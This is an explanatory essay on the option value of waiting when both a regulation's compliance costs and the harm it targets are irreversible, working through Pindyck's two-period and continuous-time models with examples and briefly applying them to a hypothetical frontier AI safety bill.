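# When to regulate if both compliance costs and harm are irreversible: the economics and its application to frontier AI

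## Two irreversibilities and the decision to regulate now or later

Regulators often must choose between acting on a danger now and waiting until they know more. The choice becomes hard when complying with a rule costs money that nobody can recover and the danger, if real, does damage that nobody can repair. Environmental economists have studied this problem since the early 1970s, first for dams and wilderness and later for acid rain and global warming. Lawmakers now face a version of it with artificial intelligence.

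Suppose a legislature is considering a safety bill for frontier developers, companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The bill would require them to test each new model for dangerous capabilities before release and guard it against theft. The legislature can pass the bill this year or wait two years, by which time researchers should know more about how dangerous such models are and which precautions work. If it acts now and the danger turns out to be slight, repealing the law would not recover the money the companies had already spent on complying. If it waits and the danger turns out to be serious, the harm may occur during those two years, and no later law would undo it.

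### What the static cost-benefit test leaves out

Analysts usually judge such a bill by the static cost-benefit test. They recommend it if its net present value, meaning its expected discounted benefits minus its expected discounted costs, is positive. "Expected" means averaged over the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. "Discounted" means that a benefit or cost counts for less the later it comes, and how much less depends heavily on the discount rate. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, calculates that a benefit of $100 fifty years from now is worth about $37 today at a rate of 2 per cent, but only $14 at 4 per cent.

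For the AI bill, that means estimating the harm the law would prevent, subtracting the cost of compliance, and checking whether the result is positive. This test compares passing the bill now with never passing it, and omits the option of passing the same bill two years later.

In an earlier paper, *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology economist Pindyck (1998) says that the standard framework ignores uncertainty about future costs and benefits, irreversibility, and the fact that adopting a policy is "rarely a now or never proposition". The three omissions matter in combination. If the legislature could repeal the law and recover every dollar, and could also reverse any harm it had allowed, it could do whatever looked best this year and correct itself later. If this year were its only chance to act, it would be right to compare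 acting now with never acting. And if it knew the future, it would learn nothing by waiting. Pindyck illustrates the last case with a wilderness that could become a resort. Someone who knew the value of both for the next two hundred years could compare them once, choose, and never regret it.

Time alone does not help much either, because a legislature that waits two years and learns nothing still faces the same decision. The OECD, the organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments on economic policy, adds the opportunity to learn as a separate condition. Learning need not be complete, though. In Pindyck's 1998 model, information arrives continually but some uncertainty always remains, and he sees little evidence that the uncertainty over the social cost of global warming or acid rain will ever go away. Since waiting for all the facts could mean waiting forever, the case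 for delay has to rest on what a given period of waiting is likely to reveal.

### The terms

A *sunk cost* is spending that nobody can recover if the decision behind it is later reversed. A power company that fits a scrubber (equipment that removes sulphur from the exhaust of a coal-fired station) cannot recover the money if the government later drops the rule. Pindyck also counts the extra price that a utility pays each year for low-sulphur coal, provided that adopting the policy commits the utility to paying it. If the annual expense would stop on the day of repeal, the part not yet paid is not sunk.

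*Irreversible harm* is damage that later action cannot undo, or can undo only slowly or in part. If a dam floods a valley, draining the reservoir does not bring back what lived there. The buildup of greenhouse gases is partly irreversible, since their concentration would take many years to fall even after drastic cuts in emissions.

The *option value of waiting* is what a decision maker gains by keeping a decision open until more is known. A government that delays ordering scrubbers can still order them next year, and by then it may have learned that the sulphur does less harm than it feared. *Quasi-option value* is the environmental economists' name for the gain from avoiding an irreversible step while information is still arriving. A valley left dry for another ten years can still become a reservoir if the country turns out to need the power. The "quasi" distinguishes the term from "option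 value", which already had another meaning in environmental economics that depends on people's dislike of risk. Quasi-option value exists even for a planner who cares only about average outcomes, because that planner still gains from learning more before committing.

### From the valley to the scrubber

Economists studied the irreversible loss of natural areas decades before they studied irreversible spending on pollution controls. Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972), in *The Economics of Environmental Preservation*, asked whether to preserve Hells Canyon on the Snake River or build another hydroelectric project there. They modeled irreversibility as a constraint that the developed area can never shrink. Under that constraint, a planner should sometimes refuse to build even though this year's benefits exceed this year's costs, because she would soon want the canyon back. They thought the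 value of developing Hells Canyon was falling relative to the value of preserving it. A hydroelectric dam is worth what it saves compared with the next-cheapest source of power, and newer power plants kept shrinking that saving, while demand for wilderness recreation was growing fast. They concluded that the project should go ahead immediately, if at all.

In the canyon analysis, irreversibility changes the decision even though the trends are known, which is slightly at odds with Pindyck's claim that irreversibility matters only under uncertainty. But a planner with perfect foresight can account for irreversibility from the start by considering the whole future instead of only the current year. She will have nothing to regret, and she cannot gain by waiting for more information.

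Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, dropped the assumption of foresight. They showed that in some important cases uncertainty alone lowers the net benefits of an activity with environmental costs, so an efficient policy will generally restrict the activity somewhat. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, later restated the argument in its simplest form. A planner decides whether to develop a tract of land now or preserve it. Development is permanent, but if she preserves the land she can decide again later, after learning what it is worth in each use, and develop it only if development proves better. A planner who makes the later choice using today's average values, as if she would never learn anything, puts too low a value on preservation. The gap between the two valuations is the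 quasi-option value. It is zero if nothing she might learn would change her mind, and it is never negative. Fisher concedes that ignoring the learning may look irrational, but writes that "generations of benefit/cost analysts, including the present author" had done so.

Claude Henry reached a similar result in 1974 and called it the irreversibility effect. He found that expected learning favours the action that keeps more choices open. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) paraphrases this as a prediction that a rational agent who expects more information before making future choices will take a less irreversible position today. The choices of subjects in the paper's experiment strongly supported the prediction.

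Even so, postponing an irreversible project is not always best. Costello and Kolstad (2015), in *Mining with Environmental Risk*, describe quasi-option value as a nudge toward postponement that will not matter when a project's expected benefits are far above its costs. In their fable, a king's gold deposit would yield a profit of 50 billion Cubits, with a 1 per cent chance of 51 billion in environmental damage that would come to light only after decades. The static test favours mining by a wide margin. If the king knew beforehand whether the damage would occur, he would change his decision in only one case in a hundred, avoiding a net loss of 1 billion. The information is therefore worth about 10 million Cubits on average, before any discounting, compared with about 49.5 billion for the project.

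Costello and Kolstad still side with the adviser who tells the king to delay, but their reason is specific to minerals. Ore in the ground tends to gain value at roughly the rate of interest, so the king loses almost nothing by waiting, and even a tiny gain from learning can justify delay. Delaying a dam by a year, however, loses a year of electricity, and delaying a safety law by a year likewise loses a year of protection.

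Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, puts the corrected decision rule in a single line. Carry out an irreversible project now only if

NPV > QOV + SOV

where NPV is the net present value from the static test, QOV is the quasi-option value, and SOV is what he calls the simple option value: the worth of still being able to do the project later, even for someone who learns nothing in the meantime. A positive net present value is no longer enough. It has to be large enough to pay for giving up the chance to decide later.

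Meanwhile, economists had reached much the same idea by studying business investment. Dixit and Pindyck (1994), in *Investment under Uncertainty*, gave the first detailed account of a theory in which firms cannot reverse most of their investments and never know their future returns for sure. Suppose a company is considering building a factory, and the price of its product may rise or fall next year. If it builds now, it earns a year of sales but commits itself before knowing the price. If it waits, it can see the price first and build only if it has risen. The opportunity to invest is like a call option, the right to buy a share at a fixed price. Investing uses up the option, and the option's lost value is part of the cost of investing.

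Economists have disagreed about whether the two literatures measure the same thing. Fisher claimed in 1997 that they do. Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, found flaws in his proof, and Traeger agrees that the measures differ. The quasi-option value is the value of learning, given that one has postponed the decision. The Dixit-Pindyck value is the net gain from being able to postpone, given that one will learn, and it falls to zero when acting at once is better. All of them accept that keeping a decision open can be valuable, but they disagree about what to subtract from what when calculating that value.

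### The same reasoning on both sides of a rule

The two literatures conflict when applied to regulation. A government that orders coal stations to install scrubbers is making their owners commit money irreversibly. While the government is still learning how much harm the sulphur does, the reasoning from the factory example favours delaying the order, but the reasoning from the valley example favours stopping the pollution now. Both favour putting off an irreversible step, which is the investment in the first case and the environmental damage in the second. The planner at Hells Canyon could preserve every choice by leaving the canyon alone. The government can't, because money spent on scrubbers is gone and, without them, acid keeps accumulating in the lakes.

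Pindyck writes that environmental policy involves two kinds of irreversibility, which "work in opposite directions". The sunk costs of compliance bias the static test in favour of adoption, because the test leaves out the lost chance to learn more before spending. Irreversible harm biases the test against adoption. Acting now brings what he calls a "sunk benefit", damage avoided that no later policy could have repaired, and an analyst who assumes the damage can be fixed later will undervalue it. A rule may therefore be worth adopting now even if it fails the static test, or worth postponing even if it passes.

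Pindyck imagines a long-lived pollutant under a quota. If it proves less harmful than expected, the government can relax the quota. If it proves more harmful, even a much stricter quota will take years to bring the concentration down. Only the second outcome would cause lasting regret, and its possibility is a reason to be strict now. In his opposite example, the pollutant disappears quickly but companies must install long-lived equipment to control it. If the pollutant then proves nearly harmless, the equipment will already be in place, and that possibility is a reason to wait. Both reasons get stronger when uncertainty is greater and when information will resolve it sooner, so a legislature can't decide whether to regulate now or later from the degree of uncertainty alone.

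A legislature that waits to regulate frontier AI leaves developers with whatever precautions they have chosen for themselves. Several developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the model capabilities they consider dangerous, how they test for them, and what safeguards they will apply if they find them. These frameworks are voluntary, and each company can rewrite its own. The cost of a law is therefore only the spending that companies would not have done anyway, and its benefit is only the prevention of harm that their own precautions would have let through. If a developer has already built a testing team under its own framework, that money is sunk whether or not the bill passes, and it should not count as a reason to wait.

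## A two-period model of the choice

Pindyck's *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (2001) includes both irreversibilities in a model simple enough to check with a calculator. A government can adopt a rule against a pollutant today, or it can wait ten years, learn how much harm the pollutant does, and then decide whether to adopt the rule.

### Adopting now or waiting ten years

Polluters emit 300,000 tons a year. Every ton in the environment does $20 of harm a year, and 2 per cent of the stock disappears by itself each year (the decay rate, δ). The rule would end emissions for good, at a sunk cost of $2 billion. In year ten the annual harm per ton will either rise to $30 or fall to $10, with equal probability, and then stay there. The government will find out which, whether or not it has adopted the rule by then. Pindyck discounts at 4 per cent a year.

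A ton emitted today does harm for as long as it lasts, and the discounted total is $20 ÷ (0.04 + 0.02), or about $333. A year's emissions therefore do $100 million of harm, and emissions that continue forever do $2.5 billion. The rule would prevent all of this harm for $2 billion, so its net present value is $0.5 billion and it passes the static cost-benefit test.

A government that waits will adopt the rule in year ten only if the harm has risen to $30 per ton. Pindyck confirms that adopting it then is the right choice, because with no further chance to delay, the rule pays for itself once the harm exceeds $16 per ton. He then uses two amounts to compare acting now with waiting. FC, the opportunity cost of acting now, is what the government can expect to save on compliance by waiting. FB, the opportunity benefit of acting now, is the extra damage it can expect if it waits.

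FC = K × (1 − ½e^(−rT))

FB = Eθ/[r(r + δ)] × (1 − e^(−rT)) + ½ × Eθ_L/[r(r + δ)] × e^(−rT)

K is the sunk cost, r the discount rate, T the length of the wait, E the yearly emissions, θ today's harm per ton and θ_L the harm per ton if the harm turns out to be mild. (Pindyck also includes a factor, which he sets to one, for the share of emissions the environment absorbs.) The expression e^(−rT) is today's value of a dollar paid T years from now, here about 67 cents.

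Acting now costs $2 billion for certain. Waiting means a 50% chance of paying $2 billion in ten years, which is worth $0.670 billion today, so FC is $1.330 billion. The first part of FB is the damage from the emissions that the government allows during the ten-year wait, $0.824 billion. The second part is the damage from emissions after year ten if the harm proves mild, because the government then never adopts the rule. This adds $0.419 billion, so FB is $1.243 billion. Waiting is therefore better by $0.087 billion, even though the rule passes the static test by half a billion dollars.

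The effect of waiting can be split into two parts. If the government postpones the rule for ten years whatever it learns, the net benefit of $0.5 billion comes ten years late and loses about a third of its value, $0.165 billion. If the government can also cancel the postponed rule when the harm proves mild, it avoids a $2 billion cost that would have prevented only $1.25 billion of damage, saving $0.75 billion. A one-in-two chance of that saving in ten years is worth $0.251 billion today. This gain exceeds the loss from delay by the same $0.087 billion.

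The $0.251 billion is the quasi-option value, the gain from learning. A government that learned nothing could still adopt the rule in year ten, and that simple option is worth $0.335 billion today. Traeger's test is whether the rule's net present value exceeds the sum of these two values. The rule fails the test because its net present value is $0.5 billion and the sum is $0.587 billion.

Pindyck admits that the ten-year wait is arbitrary, and the result is sensitive to it. Under his formulas, if the same information arrived after two years, waiting would be worth about $0.31 billion more than acting now. If it took more than fourteen years, acting now would be better.

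### Slower decay and wider uncertainty

Pindyck next changes the decay rate and the spread of outcomes. The amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Case | FC | FB | Advantage of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case: 2 per cent decay, harm of $10 or $30 | 1.330 | 1.243 | 0.087 |
| Decay of 1 per cent | 1.330 | 1.492 | −0.162 |
| Harm of $0 or $40 | 1.330 | 0.824 | 0.506 |
| Decay of 1 per cent, harm of $0 or $40 | 1.330 | 0.989 | 0.341 |

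Halving the decay rate makes acting now the better choice. Pindyck attributes this to the greater irreversibility of the damage, which is partly right, but a pollutant that lasts longer also does more harm in total. Each ton now does $400 of damage instead of $333, and the rule's net present value doubles to $1 billion, so the change also shows up in the static test. If the yearly harm per ton were one-sixth lower at the same time, the total would return to $2.5 billion and every figure would match the first row. The decay rate enters the formulas only through the total damage a ton does, so the model gives the same decision for a slight, lasting harm as for a serious, brief one if the totals are equal.

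Pommeret and Prieur (2009) make a related criticism in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design*. They write that Pindyck's published papers on the subject assume environmental damage is irreversible, but that this assumption generates no option value. The two-period model supports this. Sunk costs in the model can justify postponing a rule that passes the static test, but no choice of numbers justifies adopting today a rule that fails it, even though the damage is permanent. Permanent damage could justify adopting such a rule only if today's pollution limited what a government can do later. Pindyck's linear damages rule this out, because an extra ton today changes neither the cost nor the benefit of cutting emissions in year ten.

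### The good news principle

In the third row the average harm is still $20, but uncertainty is greater, and waiting is better by a much larger margin. FC stays the same because the government still has a one-in-two chance of regretting having spent the $2 billion. FB falls because in the mild case the pollution that continues after year ten now does no harm.

The value of waiting depends only on the consequences of the mild outcome. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle", adapting Ben Bernanke's 1983 "bad news principle". Mild harm is good news for society, although it is bad news for anyone who has already paid for the equipment. If the harm proves severe, the rule will be in force from year ten whichever choice the government makes today. The two choices then differ only in when the government pays and in ten years of emissions, which the model values at the average harm, and that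 average has not changed. Pindyck concedes that the principle may seem counterintuitive, since one might expect long-lasting damage to make the severe outcome the important one.

The principle depends on holding that average fixed. Suppose the severe outcome is $40 per ton and the mild one is still $10, so that the average and today's harm both rise to $25. On Pindyck's formulas, acting now is then better than waiting by about $0.12 billion. A regulator who learns that the worst case is worse than she thought, with no offsetting improvement elsewhere, therefore has more reason to act now.

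The principle also assumes that the government can still deal with the severe outcome after the wait. In year ten it can adopt the same rule, at the same price, and end emissions at once. The only harm from waiting is the damage from ten years of pollution. If a catastrophe could strike during those ten years, the principle would fail.

### A rule that can be repealed

So far, none of the $2 billion could be recovered. Pindyck next allows the government to adopt the rule now, repeal it in year ten if the harm proves mild, and recover a share φ of the cost. He has in mind a cost that includes yearly payments, which would stop on repeal.

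The option to repeal has value only if the recoverable share exceeds 0.625. By year ten the equipment is in place and preventing $1.25 billion of damage even in the mild case, so repeal makes sense only if it recovers more than that. If the share is lower, the government would keep the rule even after learning that it had been a mistake.

At a recoverable share of 0.9, acting now is better than waiting by $0.098 billion. Repeal reduces FC more than FB. FC falls by $0.60 billion because the government expects to get some of its money back. FB falls by $0.42 billion because, in the mild case, pollution resumes after year ten whether the government acted early or waited.

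Acting now and waiting break even when the recoverable share of the cost is 0.754. Pindyck gives this figure for the wider spread of $0 or $40, but it also holds in the base case because the mild harm drops out of the formula once repeal is worthwhile. Between 0.625 and 0.754, the government would use its power to repeal but should still wait. Above 0.754 it should act now, and widening the spread no longer changes the answer. At 0.9, for example, the advantage of acting now is $0.098 billion with either pair of outcomes. If the whole cost were recoverable, the static test would give the right answer, and acting now would be better by $0.165 billion, exactly the cost of delaying the rule by ten years.

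Requiring about three-quarters of the money to be recoverable is demanding, but that figure depends on the numbers in this example. A rule that passed the static test by a wider margin would require a smaller recoverable share. With a sunk cost of $1.8 billion instead of $2 billion, for example, acting now is better under the same formulas even if none of the money is recoverable.

The recoverable share also depends on what companies expect. If they think the government may repeal the rule in year ten, Pindyck notes, they will probably delay some investments until they know, which leaves less money sunk and makes the share larger. Expectations can also lead companies to invest earlier. Dijkstra and van Soest (2003), in *Environmental Uncertainty and Irreversible Investments in Abatement Technology*, study companies that can buy long-lived cleaner equipment before anyone knows how harmful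 their emissions are. A company that expects high pollution taxes later has a reason to buy early, and the equipment may turn out to be unnecessary. If companies face similar investment costs, the government may therefore do best to lower today's tax when its estimate of the damage goes up.

Pindyck doubts that governments repeal much. He thinks environmental policy is often inherently irreversible and gives the US Clean Air Act as an example, though he allows that complete irreversibility may be an extreme assumption.

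### A smaller rule now

In another version of the model, the government can cut only some of the emissions, and each further ton costs more to cut than the last. The first ton costs $4,000 to eliminate permanently, and ending all emissions costs $3 billion. The best rule to adopt today would cut about 108,000 of the 300,000 tons, for a net benefit of $0.234 billion. A government that waits would cut 212,500 tons if the harm proved severe and only about 4,000 if it proved mild. The net benefit of waiting is $0.068 billion higher than that of acting now. If the first ton costs only $1,000, acting now is better by $0.076 billion.

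In this comparison the government sets the size of the cut once, either today or in year ten. Suppose instead that it could start with a small cut and tighten the rule later, paying only for the additional tons. If the first ton costs $4,000 to cut, the best policy under Pindyck's numbers is to cut about 56,000 tons today and raise the cut to 212,500 only if the harm proves severe. This is worth about $0.04 billion more than waiting, the better of his two choices. The cheapest tons are worth cutting at once because the government would lose little if cutting them proved unnecessary.

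Pindyck argues that a government can't easily proceed in steps, adjusting a carbon tax every few years as it learns more, because adopting a policy also involves large political sunk costs. Policies are difficult to adopt and difficult to change once in force. If he is right, a legislature that passes a weak law may not get another chance for some time. This argument depends on how legislatures work, so it will be stronger in some countries than in others.

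### What faster learning does to emissions today

The economist Charles Kolstad assumed that a government would learn more about the damage from warming, and asked whether the prospect of learning should make it emit less or more today. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) weighs the risk of lasting damage against the risk of wasted equipment, as Pindyck does.

Kolstad had already reached the main result in 1992, using a three-period model that Pindyck's 1998 paper summarises. The pollutant in that model never decays. If reducing emissions involves no sunk cost, faster learning lowers first-period emissions, as Arrow and Fisher would have predicted. If the cost is at least partly sunk, faster learning can either raise or lower them.

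Pommeret and Prieur explain that in the 1996 version, the direction depends on several parameters, including how fast greenhouse gases leave the atmosphere and how fast the control equipment wears out. If equipment lasts five years, buying it unnecessarily is a mistake that lasts five years, while emitting a gas that stays in the atmosphere for centuries is a mistake that lasts much longer. Pommeret and Prieur object to how Kolstad models sunk equipment. He assumes that once companies have installed it, their emissions cannot rise above a certain level, but a company with clean equipment can still emit more by producing more.

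In a second 1996 paper, *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation*, Kolstad tried to find out which effect is larger for the climate. He built a numerical model of the economy and the climate in which the damage from warming is uncertain and learning gradually resolves the uncertainty. Sunk equipment affected the best level of control, but permanent damage did not. Uncertainty and irreversibility together made weaker controls and higher emissions optimal. Dijkstra and van Soest take this to suggest that only the irreversibility of the investment matters.

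The same paper suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one because it may leave more flexibility. A tax that will expire gives companies less reason to commit money for decades, which in Pindyck's terms raises the recoverable share.

### When permanent harm limits later choices

It seems odd that the permanence of a greenhouse gas should make no difference. The explanation lies in an older paper on how the prospect of information affects decisions, *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980). In its example, a planner has a stretch of farmland. She can pave some of it for highways now and more later, but she cannot turn a highway back into a farm. Before the second decision, she will receive a message about how valuable farms and highways will be. Epstein asks how expecting a more informative message should change the amount she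 paves now.

Suppose she might leave one acre unpaved, and there are two equally likely messages. After the first, the acre is worth $10 more as farm than as highway; after the second, it is worth $6 less. If she will never see the message, farming the acre is worth $2 more on average, the mean of plus 10 and minus 6. If she will see it, she can pave the acre after the second message and avoid the $6 loss. Keeping the acre is then worth $5 more on average, the mean of 10 and 0, so the prospect of learning gives her a stronger reason not to pave now.

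If the acre were still worth $4 more as farmland after the second message, she would farm it after either message. Keeping it would be worth $7 whether or not she learned anything, so the information would not affect what she should do today. The same is true if she would pave the acre after both messages. Epstein shows that, in general, better information affects how much she should pave today only if some messages would make her want more farmland than she has left and others would not. In the model's terms, the constraint that paved land stays paved must bind after some messages and not after others.

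The mathematics also applies to sunk costs. Epstein describes a manufacturer who can order machines early at a low price or later at a higher one, but cannot cancel an order. The better the information she expects to have before the second order, the smaller her first order should be.

Epstein's general theorem depends on how much a little more of today's action adds to the best result obtainable later, and how that amount varies with the probabilities the decision maker assigns to the possible outcomes. If the amount is a convex function of those probabilities, meaning that its value at an average of two beliefs is never more than the average of its values at each, better information favours more of the action. If it is concave, better information favours less. If it is neither, the answer depends on the information. When the choice is all or nothing, as with a dam, expected learning always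 favours the reversible option, but this can fail when the choice is how much to do. In one of Epstein's examples, a person decides how much of her wealth to spend now. She cannot get back what she spends, but for some preferences the prospect of better information about her investments should make her spend more today, because she expects to invest better later and so has less need to save.

Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, show that even the simplest model of global warming satisfies neither of Epstein's conditions, so his theorem does not determine whether expecting to learn should raise or lower emissions today. They derive a different condition under which expected learning favours lower emissions. In the working-paper version, they also adapt an existing numerical model of warming and find that for most parameter values a government that expects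 to learn should cut emissions *less* today than one that does not.

Unlike in the farmland example, a ton of carbon dioxide both adds to future damage and may leave a future government with fewer choices. Because of the first effect, the prospect of learning can be a reason to emit more now. Suppose that each additional ton in the atmosphere does more harm than the last. If a future government learns that the harm is severe, it will cut emissions sharply and so keep the stock down in the cases where an extra ton would hurt most. A ton emitted today then does less expected damage than it would if no one learned more about the harm.

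The second effect appears only when the future government would want to cut emissions below zero but can't. Ulph and Ulph, like Kolstad, represent irreversibility by assuming that emissions can fall to zero but no lower, so no one can take gas back out of the air. Suppose the best response to a severe finding is to emit 30 units in the next period. If people emit one unit too many today, the government can offset it by allowing only 29, even though the gas itself is permanent. If the best response were instead to remove 10 units from the atmosphere, even zero emissions would not be enough, and no later policy could offset the extra unit.

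In Kolstad's simulation, the zero floor on emissions never binds, because the government still wants to emit something whatever it learns. His finding that the permanence of damage is irrelevant therefore depends on the range of climate damage he considered, and a range with worse outcomes could reverse it.

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher think the critics went too far. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (2002) points out that conditions such as Epstein's are sufficient but not necessary, so expected learning may still favour the more flexible choice in a model that fails to meet them. They propose a broader definition, under which the irreversibility effect exists if better information moves today's decision closer to the point that leaves the most freedom later. Under this definition, they find the effect in one of the examples that Epstein had treated as ambiguous, and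 they regard the two cases where it really fails as special and probably unimportant in practice. This is a fair correction to the theory, but it does not remove Ulph and Ulph's numerical result that learning favoured higher emissions for most parameter values.

Pommeret and Prieur later combined the floor on emissions with a sunk cost of control in one model and found that either could have the larger effect on the best level of pollution. When control was cheap, the value of being able to adopt it later outweighed the risk of permanent damage, and the best level was higher than without any irreversibility. The option to wait was less attractive when control was expensive, and the best level was then lower. It was also lower with the numbers they considered realistic, so a government that ignored both irreversibilities might allow too much pollution.

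## How uncertainty raises the threshold for adopting a rule

In the two-period model, the government can act only today or in year ten, when it learns everything. Pindyck drops both assumptions in the main model of his 1998 paper. The harm from each ton of pollution keeps changing, and the government can adopt the rule on any day but never knows what the harm will be later. Since it has no fixed date to wait for, it needs an adoption threshold, the level of current harm at which adopting the rule becomes better than waiting.

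### The multiplier

The pollution behaves as before. The difference is in how θ, the harm per ton, moves:

dθ = αθ dt + σθ dz

Over a short interval dt, θ grows at an expected rate α and also receives a random shock, dz, which is as likely to be positive as negative. The volatility σ determines how large the shocks are relative to θ. Economists often model share prices this way. If α is zero and σ is 0.2, harm that starts at $20 a ton has about a two-in-three chance of being between $9 and $31 after ten years. That is roughly the spread in the earlier example, where harm would be either $10 or $30.

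The government knows the current value of θ but not next year's. Its learning is passive, meaning that it learns θ's new value as time passes, whatever it does.

Under the static cost-benefit test, the government should adopt the rule as soon as the discounted harm from all future emissions equals the sunk cost K. With yearly emissions of E, a decay rate of δ and a discount rate of r, that happens when θ reaches

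θ_static = (K/E) × (r − α)(r + δ − α)

The best policy is to hold out for a higher level:

θ* = γ/(γ − 1) × θ_static

γ = ½ − α/σ² + √[(α/σ² − ½)² + 2r/σ²]

As long as r exceeds α, γ is greater than one, and so is the multiplier γ/(γ − 1). Higher volatility makes γ smaller and the multiplier larger.

To see what γ does, suppose the government plans to adopt the rule when θ first reaches some higher level θ′. A dollar received then is worth (θ/θ′)^γ dollars today, allowing for both the uncertain delay and the chance that θ never reaches θ′. A higher θ′ gives the government a larger net benefit when it acts, but each dollar of that benefit is worth less today.

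Pindyck's example uses the same numbers as the two-period example. He assumes no trend in the harm, so α is zero. The static threshold is again $16, below today's harm of $20. If σ is 0.2, γ is exactly 2, the multiplier is 2 and the adoption threshold is $32. His formulas give the following values for other possible choices, with net benefits in billions of dollars.

| Adopt when harm per ton reaches | Value today of $1 received then | Net benefit then | Net benefit, valued today |
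|---|---|---|---|
| $20 (at once) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $25 | 0.64 | 1.13 | 0.72 |
| $32 | 0.39 | 2.00 | 0.78 |
| $40 | 0.25 | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| $50 | 0.16 | 4.25 | 0.68 |

Waiting until the harm reaches $32 is worth $0.28 billion more than adopting the rule at once. At $32, the rule prevents $4 billion of harm at a cost of $2 billion, so a multiplier of 2 means that the government should require benefits of twice the cost. Waiting is worth more because the harm may never reach $32, in which case the $2 billion is never spent. If θ has no trend, the chance of this is three in eight.

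The threshold rises steeply with volatility, from about $60 when σ is 0.4 to $101 when σ is 0.6 and $158 when σ is 0.8. Even a little volatility changes the decision in this example, because at today's $20, waiting is the better choice under the formula once σ exceeds about 0.063.

Pindyck uses these results to argue that analysts spend too much time on the discount rate. Near his base case, raising the discount rate by one percentage point or σ by 0.1 increases the threshold by roughly a third. But he says that plausible discount rates for climate policy lie between 2 and 5 per cent, while plausible values of σ cover a much wider range, and that most studies implicitly set σ to zero. He is right that σ deserves more attention, but the discount rate still matters a great deal. With σ at 0.2, raising the discount rate from 2 to 5 per cent increases the threshold from about $14 to about $43.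 The increase comes through the static test, while the multiplier falls from 2.6 to 1.9.

### Cutting emissions in steps

Pindyck attributes part of the steep rise to the all-or-nothing choice. In other versions of the model, the government can choose to cut only some of the emissions. The cost of cutting each additional ton rises steadily from $5,000 for the first to $8,300 for the 300,000th, for a total of about $2 billion. Without uncertainty, the first ton is worth cutting once the harm reaches $12.

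Suppose the government can legislate only once, but can choose how much to cut. With σ at just 0.045, it should wait until the harm reaches $17 and then cut about 189,000 tons. It waits partly because it can't change the cut later, and a cut that looks right at $12 would be too small if the harm kept rising. Once σ exceeds about 0.063, it should wait until ending all emissions is worthwhile. Greater uncertainty therefore makes the rule both later and stricter.

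If the government can tighten the rule as often as it likes, the multiplier γ/(γ − 1) applies to each ton separately. At the same volatility, Pindyck's formulas give a threshold of about $14 for the first ton and about $23 for the last. The government starts earlier than if it could act only once, but later than it would under the static test. Pindyck simulated this policy 10,000 times at each of several volatilities, assuming that the harm tends to grow by 1 per cent a year. Without uncertainty, the government immediately cuts emissions from 300,000 tons to about 70,000. With more volatility, the initial cut is smaller, and average emissions remain higher twenty years later.

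### Permanent damage and recoverable costs

The decay rate δ appears in the static threshold but not in γ. If the pollution never decays (δ = 0), the static threshold in the main example falls from $16 to about $10.70 and the adoption threshold from $32 to about $21.30. Both fall by a third, so the multiplier is still 2.

At today's harm of $20, the rule would now prevent $3.75 billion of permanent damage at a cost of $2 billion, and the government should still wait. Pindyck concludes that in his framework, greater uncertainty always means greater delay, though the effect is smaller when pollution decays slowly. That is true in dollars, since uncertainty adds $10.70 to the threshold instead of $16, but the proportional increase is exactly the same.

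The unchanged multiplier supports Pommeret and Prieur's criticism that permanent damage has no option value of its own in Pindyck's work. As in the two-period model, this is because the damage is linear.

Pindyck attributes the one-sided result to a difference in size between the two mistakes. Adopting the rule commits society to the whole cost, whereas waiting a little longer commits it only to the emissions from that short time. He also cites a 1992 model by Jon Conrad in which the government can stop and restart emissions freely, so only the pollution is irreversible. The critical level of harm in that model falls as volatility rises. Damage there grows with the square of the stock, so today's emissions affect how much damage later ones cause.

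The multiplier therefore depends on the cost being sunk. Pindyck assumes that all of it is, but his example is easy to extend. Suppose the government can repeal the rule whenever it likes, recover a share φ of the cost, and pay the full price again if it changes its mind. Solving the example with σ at 0.2 then gives these thresholds:

| Recoverable share (φ) | Adoption threshold |
|---|---|
| 0 | $32 |
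| 0.5 | about $30 |
| 0.9 | about $24 |
| 1 | $16 |

Making half the cost recoverable hardly changes the threshold. Even when only a tenth of the cost is sunk, the government should wait until the harm is 50 per cent above the static threshold, and it should repeal the rule only if the harm later falls below about $10. Immediate adoption at today's harm of $20 would be right only if almost 99 per cent of the cost were recoverable, compared with about 75 per cent in the two-period model. Much of the difference is due to the length of the wait. Waiting in the two-period model means losing ten years of protection, which is a strong reason to act now, whereas a government that can reconsider every day loses little by waiting until tomorrow.

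Which model fits a legislature better depends partly on politics. A parliament that can return to a bill whenever the evidence changes is close to the continuous model. If a failed bill is unlikely to come back for years, the two-period model fits better, and the case for waiting is weaker.

### An error in the formulas for accelerating damage

Many kinds of damage grow faster than the pollution that causes them. Pindyck tried to account for this by making the yearly harm proportional to the square of the stock of pollution. In his formula, a larger stock lowers the adoption threshold but leaves the multiplier unchanged, so he concluded that accelerating damage does not change how the decision depends on uncertainty.

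*A remark on R.S. Pindyck* (Framstad, 2011) showed that Pindyck's formula was wrong and did not even have the right form. *Solving optimal timing problems in environmental economics* (Balikcioglu, Fackler and Pindyck, 2011) described a "subtle error" in the derivation that affected both of Pindyck's published papers on the subject, and solved the problems numerically instead. A doctoral thesis from North Carolina State University, *Essays on Environmental and Computational Economics* (2008), had already found that no closed-form solution exists for these cases.

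In his 1998 working paper, Pindyck writes the value of being able to adopt the rule later as a constant times θ^γ, but the "constant" he derives varies with the stock of pollution. The stock keeps changing while the government waits, and his solution omits the effect of these changes on the value of waiting.

The examples above all use linear damage, and Framstad gives a complete proof of Pindyck's solution for that case. But because of the error, if the harm per unit of exposure rises as exposure accumulates, the multiplier γ/(γ − 1) is not a reliable guide to how much extra harm a regulator should tolerate before acting.

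### When the pollution itself is unpredictable

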